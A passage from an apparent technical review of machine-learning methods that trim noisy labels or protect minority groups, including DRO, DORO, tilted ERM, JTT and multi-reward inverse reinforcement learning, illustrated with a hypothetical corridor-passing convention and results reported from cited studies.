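The correction cut the disparity by two-thirds or more in all six comparisons. The first COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models were close to chance. Accuracy was .536 with trimming alone and 1.5 points lower with the correction. A model that predicts the same thing for everyone has zero disparity, so a model that has learned little can easily have a low one. The synthetic data give clearer evidence, because accuracy also rose, from .716 with trimming alone to .727 with the correction.

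Trimming first and then applying a fairness method to the remaining examples worked less well. On the synthetic data with flips in any group, this left a disparity of .199, presumably because the fairness method could not bring back the examples that trimming had discarded.

Roh and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic disparity | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS disparity |
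|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | .716 | .424 | .536 | .145 |
| With caps but no weights | .727 | .233 | .531 | .152 |
| With weights but no caps | .718 | .070 | .520 | .110 |
| With both | .727 | .064 | .521 | .044 |

On the synthetic data, the weights accounted for most of the improvement. On COMPAS, neither the weights nor the caps helped much alone, and the caps alone left the disparity slightly higher than plain trimming did. Weights apply only to examples that the selection keeps, so they can't help a group whose distinctive examples have all been removed.

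FR-Train, an earlier method, improved accuracy much more by using a small, separate set of correctly labeled records, which for COMPAS would be about 380. It reached an accuracy of .620 with a disparity of .074, but its accuracy fell to .502 when the separate set was as noisy as the training data.

### Later methods

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, start from a similar observation about images. Methods designed for wrong labels helped some types of image at the expense of others. Label smoothing, for example, got almost no images right in the types where ordinary training was right less than half the time. Their remedy is a penalty added to the training loss:

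penalty = sum over groups of |average probability of the recorded label in the group − the same average over everyone|

These methods don't enforce strictly equal performance across groups, because a model could achieve it by doing as badly on every group as on the worst one. They also don't need anyone to record the groups, because they form them by clustering the images or by having an existing image model split the images into one large group and one small one.

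The gains were largest on very noisy and unbalanced data. When half of the labels were wrong and the largest of ten classes had 100 times as many images as the smallest, using two groups raised accuracy from 36.4% to 46.3%. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real labeling errors, the best accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 73.0%. Dividing a data set with 100 classes into 100 groups also helped little. Each training step used only 128 images, or about 1.3 per group, too few to estimate a group's performance.

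*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies that changed the data to make models fairer. Thirty-five modified existing data, six collected new data, and none did both. The most common step, in 23 studies, was to remove low-quality or bias-inducing examples or reduce their influence. Only one study considered collecting new features or labels, and it offered no procedure for doing so. New information matters most for group B, because without a record of group membership or a second observation, nobody can tell its convention from noise. The review did not compare how well the approaches work.

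### Why fairness measures can penalize a convention

Equalized odds compares groups only among people with the same recorded outcome, which is sensible for reoffending or disease. In the corridor example, however, the algorithm of Roh and colleagues can satisfy equalized odds while discarding every left pass. Suppose the designer keeps 87 records, and each cap starts at the group's actual share of the people who passed on that side. The 87 right passes have the lowest losses, so they fill the selection and all 13 left passes are dropped. The caps do not prevent this, because they compare B's left passes only with A's left passes, and the pooled model predicts both equally badly. The trained model always predicts "right", and its disparity under equalized odds is zero.

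A model that knows the groups and predicts each group's convention is correct for 97 of the 100 people, but its disparity is 0.99, close to the worst possible. Among the people who passed right, it predicts "right" for all 86 members of A and "left" for the one member of B. The model therefore scores as severely discriminatory because one person slipped from B's convention of passing left. Demographic parity, which Roh and colleagues also use, requires a model to make each prediction equally often in every group. By this measure, the model's disparity is 0.88, and the disparity of a model that always predicts "right" is again zero.

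The effect is more direct when a data set contains one correct answer for each situation instead of a record of what each person did. Suppose the designers decide that the correct answer in the corridor is "pass right". A model that predicts each group's convention then scores 100% for A and 0% for B. An engineer who wanted to close this gap would train the model to predict "right" for group B, and the fairness score would keep improving until the model no longer predicted B's convention. This would be the right correction if the label were a diagnosis, because a missed disease is a failure in any group, but the model did not fail when it predicted B's convention.

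The penalty of Wei and colleagues reflects the harm to group B because it compares predictions with what the members of each group did. But a single model can reduce it only by doing worse for group A. With groups A and B supplied and the default penalty weight of 1, the best single model for the corridor would give each side a probability of one half. A robot that followed it would choose sides at random and serve both groups equally badly. If the model also received the group record, it could fit both conventions, and the penalty would be small.

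### What a suitable measure would compare

A suitable measure would compare the model's predictions for a group with what that group's own members do. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that standard accuracy assumes a single correct label for each item. It describes a series of methods, starting with Dawid and Skene in 1979, that estimate each annotator's error rate against one hidden true label. A newer method, NUTMEG, estimates labels and annotators' competence separately for each group. In the corridor, it should return "right" for A and "left" for B, and count only the three slips as errors.

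The groups' accuracies should not have to be equal, because some groups are more predictable than others. A fairer baseline is how well a model trained on that group alone would do:

| Model | Correct for A | Correct for B | Equalized odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98% | 8% | 0 |
| Each group's own convention | 98% | 92% | 0.99 |

Under "always right", A loses nothing relative to its own model, while B loses 83 percentage points. The remaining difference between 98% and 92% comes from B's one slip, and designers should not try to remove it.

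A model can give the minority's choice much less probability without changing its most likely prediction, so accuracy doesn't detect every loss. Some researchers therefore compare the whole predicted distribution of answers with the real one. *Beyond Consensus* warns that common ways of measuring this distance may penalize some errors more than others of the same size.

The designer of a data filter could count the records it discards from each group. Trimming 13 records from the pooled data removed none of the 86 choices in which members of group A followed their own convention, but all 11 in which members of group B followed theirs.

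One measure of this kind doesn't require knowing annotators' groups. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) ranked annotators by how often they agreed with the majority vote and compared accuracy for the lowest quarter with that for the rest. The model that always predicts the majority vote had the largest gap. But the lowest quarter probably includes careless annotators as well as people with a different view, so closing the gap completely would mean learning to predict careless answers.

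### When the group record is missing or wrong

These corrections need records of group membership, which often don't exist. Collecting them can intrude on privacy, and the available categories may not match the behavior. *Beyond Consensus* warns against assuming that a person acts as their group does on average, and cites evidence that demographic descriptions explain only a small fraction of the differences between annotators. Deck and colleagues note that broad categories can hide the difficulties of smaller groups, such as elderly members of a minority.

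Trimming within groups can lose its benefit if the records capture the wrong attribute or mix the groups. If the camera operator recorded age instead, and 13% of people in each age group passed left, trimming within each age group would remove the same people as pooled trimming. If the record for group B contained its 12 members and also 12 members of A who all passed right, it would show 13 right passes and 11 left ones, and trimming would treat the left passes as errors. Group-wise trimming still assumes a sound majority, but only within each recorded group.

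A designer can check whether a record of group membership is useful before relying on it. Fitting the corridor groups separately cuts the average loss per person from 0.39 to 0.13, whereas fitting the age groups separately leaves it at 0.39. With real data, the designer should compare losses on choices that were not used to fit the models, because splitting people into many small groups tends to improve the fit to the training data.

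The law can also be an obstacle. Shekhar and colleagues point out that using group membership to make decisions is unlawful in many settings, such as employment, so FairOD uses it only in training. That would not be enough for group B, because a robot can't choose between two conventions without information about the person it is facing. If it can't use group membership, it would need some other clue, such as which side the person is already moving toward.

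### When the group is small

Group B has only 12 members, so one slip is 8% of its data and has a large effect on what the model learns about the group. The observed slip rates, 2% for A and 8% for B, may not reflect a real difference. If B's members slipped as often as A's, there would still be about a 24% chance that at least one of the 12 slipped. The designer can reduce the problem by estimating one slip rate from all 100 people and the preferred side separately for each group. *Beyond Consensus* reports that methods of this type, which share some information between annotators or groups and keep the rest separate, have been the most successful.

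Trimming inside small groups can also create false differences. Suppose 12 people have no habit and each passes on a random side. One side will lead by chance 77% of the time. If the split is seven to five and the designer trims a quarter of the records, all from the smaller side, the remaining seven to two looks like a convention.

Psychologists face the same problem in experiments that compare two groups. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, showed that removing outliers separately in each group produces too many false positives. But removing them across the pooled data can underestimate the difference when the groups do differ. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, simulated two groups whose averages differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Pooled removal mostly cut low values from the lower group and high values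 from the higher one. With 250 people in each group and a cutoff of two standard deviations, it underestimated the difference by 18%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. Villanova (2023), in *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches*, replied to André that the better choice depends on how the bad data arise.

Karch recommends keeping all the data and using robust statistics. This works well in the corridor when group membership is recorded. Taking the more common side in each group gives right for A and left for B. The designer doesn't have to choose a share of the data to trim, and the answer for B would stay the same with up to five slips among its 12 members. Applied to the pooled data, the same rule gives "right" for everyone.

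### Harmful habits and false members

Group-wise trimming protects whatever most of a group does, even when it is harmful. For example, if 12 signal technicians learned from one bad instructor to leave old wires in place, a model fitted only to that group would predict the habit, and trimming would discard the record of a lone technician who removed the wires.

Pooled trimming would remove the habit of leaving old wires in place, but only because most other technicians don't share it. If most of them did, trimming would remove the careful technicians' data instead. Either way, someone has to check what the behavior does. Group-wise fitting makes this easier because it produces a short list of differences between groups.

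People can also falsely claim to belong to a group to influence the model. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that the more strictly a model was made to treat groups of different sizes equally, the more deliberately corrupted data reduced its accuracy. Equal treatment gives each record in a small group more influence, so a few bad ones can do more damage. In the corridor, three forged records would make up 3% of the pooled data but a fifth of group B's.

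Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that an adversary who controls a fixed share of the records can make any learning method somewhat unfair, however large the sample. The unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the data, so it is about four times as large for a group with 12% of the data as for a group with half. The adversary may be able to do this without lowering accuracy, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy could miss the attack.

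Fitting separate models limits the damage, because forged records in group B would then affect only B's model. Chang and colleagues used one model for both groups in their experiments, and it lost accuracy on the majority to match its performance on the corrupted minority. Separate models don't protect group B itself, however. Eleven forged right passes would reverse its model, whereas reversing the pooled model would take 75 forged left passes. Konstantinov and Lampert stress strict data collection, which for group B would mean checking membership when recording it. Such checks are practical for a hospital with patient files, but much harder for an online platform where people describe themselves.

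## Corrections that work without group labels

When nobody has recorded group membership, a designer has to find neglected people from the data itself, usually by looking for examples with high loss. Trimming also looks for high loss, but to find errors. In the corridor example, both methods would single out the same 13 left passes, but trimming would drop them and a worst-group method would give them more weight.

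### One formula for both treatments

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, cover both treatments with one formula. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Tilted training minimizes

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss))

The designer sets a tilt, t, and each example influences the model in proportion to exp(t × loss). A positive tilt increases the influence of the examples the model fits worst, a negative tilt reduces it, and a tilt of zero gives ordinary training. In the corridor, the fitted reward gap is 1.90/(1 + t) for any tilt above −1. At −1 or below, the model always predicts "right".

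| Tilt | Reward gap in favor of right | Predicted share choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no limit | 0% |
| −0.5 | 3.80 | 2% |
| 0 | 1.90 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 46% |

A tilt of −0.5 gives almost exactly the same gap as group A's data alone. Li, Beirami and colleagues used −2 in all their experiments with outliers, which would remove group B's influence. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the tilt as a continuous range of trade-offs between fairness and robustness, but group B gains little at either end, because a negative tilt makes the robot keep right and a large positive tilt makes it choose a side at random.

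The tilt can also apply to each person's average loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, of whom 20 always labeled images correctly and 80 labeled at random. With a tilt of −2, the model reached 82.5% accuracy, as high as if they had removed the 80 beforehand. As in the ILEED test with nine erratic demonstrators, the consistent minority outweighed the erratic majority. This does not help group B, because group A is larger and just as consistent. If the camera filmed everyone many times, this version would initially give each member of B about 3% of the influence of a member of A.

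Li, Beirami and colleagues also combine a negative tilt within each class with a positive tilt between classes. They tested this on HIV-1 data with 20 examples of the common class for every one of the rare class, after reshuffling 30% of the labels. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24.0% to 77.8%, and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%. The method resembles trimming within groups, but needs only class labels, which every such data set contains. In the corridor, the classes are "right" and "left", so a strong positive tilt between them leads back to the coin toss.

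### Training for the worst population

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a risk for services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recognizer handles a minority accent badly, speakers with that accent leave, and the next version has even less of their speech to learn from. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary retraining, one group had almost no users left.

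Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, which trains a model for the worst population that someone could make by reweighting the data within a limit:

minimize over models: the largest average loss under any population Q whose distance from the data is at most (1/α − 1)²

The designer chooses α, the share of the smallest group to protect, which sets how far the reweighted data may be from the original. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of each example's relative change in weight. Every group with a share of at least α lies within the limit, so its average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimizes, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalizes the others by the square of the amount above it.

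With α at 0.12, the distance limit in the corridor is 53.8. A population in which everyone passes left is at a distance of 6.7, and one in which everyone passes right is at 0.15, so the model has to account for both and gives each side a probability of one half. If the camera measures steps and the model must choose one step for everybody, DRO returns 0 cm, which means walking straight at the oncoming person. Hashimoto and colleagues use a similar example, with groups at −1 and 1 and only 10% of people in the smaller one. Ordinary training returns about −1, and DRO returns a value near 0, close to what they call the fair estimate. The midpoint can be a fair compromise when errors grow gradually with distance, but in the corridor it works for neither group.

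DRO does better when the input shows which group a person belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues trained systems to suggest the next word of a tweet, using mixtures of African-American English and Standard-American English. They had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets in one dialect or the other, then simulated how many users would stay. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. The words already typed probably gave the system some indication of the dialect. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, so the test measures how well the suggestions fit the text better than it measures the experience of real minority users.

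Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach conflicts with outlier rejection, because an adversary can create a high-loss group that looks like a minority. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust.

### How wrong labels mislead the search

Random labeling errors are enough to cause problems for methods that retrain on a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. SELF and RAD use similar sets of errors but retrain only the last layer. Researchers often test these methods on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model that relies on the background fails on the exceptions, which make up about 5% of the training images.

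Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) and Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background. The first three rows come from *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, by Oh and colleagues. The others come from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, by Stromberg and colleagues, who started from a model trained on correct labels.

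| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% |
| END (selects by uncertainty) | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% |
| SELF after a neighbor vote | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| RAD after a neighbor vote | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Reweighting with correct group labels | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

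Searching for the neglected group by loss helps it a great deal when the labels are correct. But when 10% of labels are flipped, wrong labels outnumber the exceptions two to one. SELF is affected most because it keeps only the errors with the highest losses, which are the most likely to be mislabeled. With 20% flipped, JTT's accuracy over all the images was 13.5%, far worse than guessing between two kinds of bird, presumably because the repeated wrong labels outweighed the correct ones. An error rate of 10% is not extreme, since both papers cite a finding that up to 40% of human labels in image data can be wrong.

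Oh and colleagues also tried measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which contain natural errors. Repeating the worst-fitting examples raised the error for the worst-served group from 0.860 to 1.196, although results varied widely between runs.

Both repairs in the table would fail in the corridor. END, the method of Oh and colleagues, selects the examples that a noise-resistant model is least certain about, whatever their labels. This works for a landbird over water because the picture is unusual. But nothing distinguishes the corridor encounters before the people choose a side, so the model is equally uncertain about all 100. Stromberg and colleagues first replace each label with the majority label among the most similar examples. In the corridor, all the examples are equally similar and 87% are labeled "right", so this step would relabel all 13 left passes. They warn that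 small clusters can lie closer to the opposite class than to their own, in which case the vote spreads the wrong labels.

JTT has another problem in the corridor, even without flipped labels. If the designer counts each left pass ten times, the second model trains on 130 left passes and 87 right ones, so it favors left for everyone, including the 88 people who keep right.

Making the model resistant to noise does not solve the problem for minorities either. The 2023 paper *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* tested several noise-resistant methods on data with a 30% minority and checked how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. The match held up for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive to even a low error rate.

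### Dropping some high losses and protecting the rest

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, proposed a compromise on the question that Hashimoto and colleagues had left open. They first showed that outliers caused much of DRO's inaccuracy and instability. On the COMPAS reoffending data, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated wildly. It became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of the 5,049 training records, then deteriorated again after they flipped 20% of the remaining labels.

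Each training step of DORO works like this:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the current batch.
2. Set aside the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply DRO to the rest, with extra weight on the worst-fitting examples that remain.

An example left out of one step can be included in the next. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group for a simple form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest loss.

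| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on CelebA is large, while the one on COMPAS is negligible.

In the corridor, the result depends on how much data DORO drops. If it drops 3% and protects the 12% of the rest with the highest losses, ten left passes remain and the model still gives left and right equal probability. At 10%, three remain and the model predicts that 28% of people pass left. At 13%, none remain and the model predicts that everyone passes right, as it does with plain trimming. DORO can therefore discard an entire group smaller than ε if its members have the highest losses.

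The CelebA experiments are compatible with such a loss but do not establish it. The smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the data (1,387 of 162,770 photographs). As Zhai and colleagues raised ε, accuracy on the worst-served group rose and then fell, peaking at 0.5%. They suggest that this is close to the true share of bad data. But ε also passes the smallest group's share between 0.5% and 1%, so DORO may have begun to discard photographs of blond men. Separating the two explanations would require counting the discarded photographs from each group.

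The theory offers little protection here. Zhai and colleagues prove that the average loss of the worst-served group is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the loss that DORO minimizes, and the other is

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ limits the typical size of the losses. A group with share α can never have an average loss above σ/√α anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing once ε exceeds roughly α/9. For group B that happens at 1.3%, and for the blond men at about 0.1%, well below the best setting. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid this kind of error altogether. Their proof uses a data set whose rare, high-loss records could equally well be part of the sound population or contamination, the same ambiguity as in the corridor.

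DORO also depends on group labels more than its description suggests. Zhai and colleagues trained without them but used them on held-out data to choose the best model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, DORO's accuracy on the worst-served CelebA group fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, no better than the 45.8% that ordinary training achieved with the same selection method. RAD, SELF and END also use group labels on held-out data. A designer with no group labels should therefore expect results well below the published figures.

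*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and that its filter can fail even at estimating a simple average. *Contextures* (2025) presents DORO as a remedy for DRO's sensitivity to outliers, but questions whether DRO methods in general improve performance when the population changes.

### Groups above a minimum size

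DRO and DORO need a figure for the size of the smallest group worth protecting. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, describe a way to estimate it without learning who belongs to the group. Each person privately tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully whether they are a member, and on heads they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If a share β says yes, the group's share is 2β − 1/2. In the corridor, about 31 of the 100 people would say yes, which gives 12%. With so few people, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and reducing it to one would take some 10,000 people. The designer also has to know which group to ask about.

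Li, Yao and colleagues weight examples by their gradients instead of their losses. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model, and it gets more weight if it pushes the same way as the worst-fitting share α of examples. On census records, with α at 4.8%, this gave 79.8% accuracy for the worst-served group, compared with 69.7% for DRO and 81.2% for a method that used the group labels.

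The outlier-robust version, IRWO, clusters the examples by their gradients once per epoch and removes any that lie in sparse regions. The idea comes from *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022), which also uses the clusters as substitute group labels. This filter treats group B better than DORO's. The 13 left passes all push the model in the same direction, so they form a dense cluster and the filter keeps them, whereas DORO may drop them for their high losses. The filter would still remove scattered errors.

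The filter does require a cluster to reach a minimum density. If it needs at least five similar examples, group B would pass when the algorithm processes all 100 records together. But a random batch of 20 contains only 2.6 left passes on average, so the filter would flag them in most batches. Li, Yao and colleagues give the same warning about minorities in small batches, and cluster the entire training set. Errors that all point the same way would also pass the filter. And since IRWO still trains one model, the robot would not learn when to keep left just because group B's records are kept.

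### Fitting several rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning can instead fit several rewards and assign each person to one of them. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the approach to 2011, when Babes and colleagues clustered recordings by the reward that best explained them:

1. Start with K guessed rewards.
2. For each person, calculate how probable their recordings are under each reward, and convert the results into probabilities of membership.
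3. Refit each reward, counting every person in proportion to their probability of membership.
4. Return to step 2 until the rewards stop changing.

Reliability weighting similarly alternates between weighting people and estimating the reward, but it has only one reward, so a person who fits it badly can only lose influence. This method adds a second reward that the same person may fit well. It can recover "keep right" and "keep left" in the corridor if it has several recordings of each person. One recording each is not enough, because a single convention would then fit the data as well as two.

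Designers choose the number of rewards in different ways. One is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for each number it fits:

BIC = (fitted numbers) × ln(people) − 2 × ln(probability of the data)

A lower score is better. With three recordings per person, using two groups improves the second term by about 84 points on average and adds a penalty of only 9, because it needs two more numbers. BIC therefore easily finds group B. The penalty grows as the reward becomes more detailed. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* mentions a study of students that used 17 features. If the corridor reward had a separate weight for each of 17 features, a second group would need 18 more numbers and the penalty would be 83 points, almost the entire gain. BIC could then miss group B because the designer had described the corridor in more detail.

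Bayesian nonparametric methods do not fix the number of rewards in advance. Choi and Kim (2012) used a Dirichlet process, under which a person joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant. This favors large groups but still allows tiny ones. Suppose the 88 members of group A include one left-keeper, the constant is 1, and every rate of passing left is equally likely for a new group. The chance that this person forms a new group is 20% after one left pass, 88% after two, and above 99% after three. Even a group of one can therefore survive if the camera films that person often enough. A larger constant makes new groups more likely, including groups that consist of somebody's errors.

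Another correction is to group the behavior before fitting any reward, as *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If a designer groups by density, as IRWO does, small groups must again meet a minimum size.

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns each step of a recording to one of K rewards, based on what is observable at that step. The designer has to choose K, but the assignment could help a robot that meets a stranger. If people drift to their usual side before they meet, and the corridor record includes that drift as well as the final side, the robot could use the drift to choose between "keep right" and "keep left" without knowing the person's group.

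### Is a cluster a mistake or a convention?

Clustering does not separate conventions from shared mistakes, since the badly trained signal technicians would form as neat a cluster as group B.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with public goods games, in which players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The researchers settled on two rewards, which correspond to cooperating and defecting, because going from one to two brought the largest improvement on held-out data. Some players cooperated throughout, while others consistently kept their money and still benefited from the pot. The method models both groups equally well. The researchers can call the second group free riders because they know from the payoffs that it gains at the others' expense. Without the payoffs, they could identify it only as a minority with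 a stable way of playing.

Other players had roughly a 50% chance of switching between the two rewards each round, which the paper interprets as a distinct way of deciding rather than as noise. A method that estimates skill might instead rate these players as random. Both interpretations can fit the same choices unless the switches follow something observable, such as what the other players just did. In the corridor, a person who passes left half the time could be careless or adapting to members of both groups, and distinguishing the two would require a record of whom they met.

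### Asking the people whom a filter flags

Designers can also ask people why they acted as they did. If someone asked the 13 left-passers whether they had passed on the side they meant to, two would say no and 11 would say yes, assuming they remembered and answered honestly. These short interviews would separate group A's slips from group B's convention without group labels, but they would miss B's own slip. Clustering can reduce the number of interviews, since a few members of each cluster may be enough to explain a shared habit. But interviews would not expose a shared mistake, because the technicians would defend their shared mistake too.

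Hashimoto and colleagues were surprised to find in their autocomplete test that users typing the minority dialect were more satisfied with the DRO system than users typing the majority dialect. The users' written comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss had not captured.
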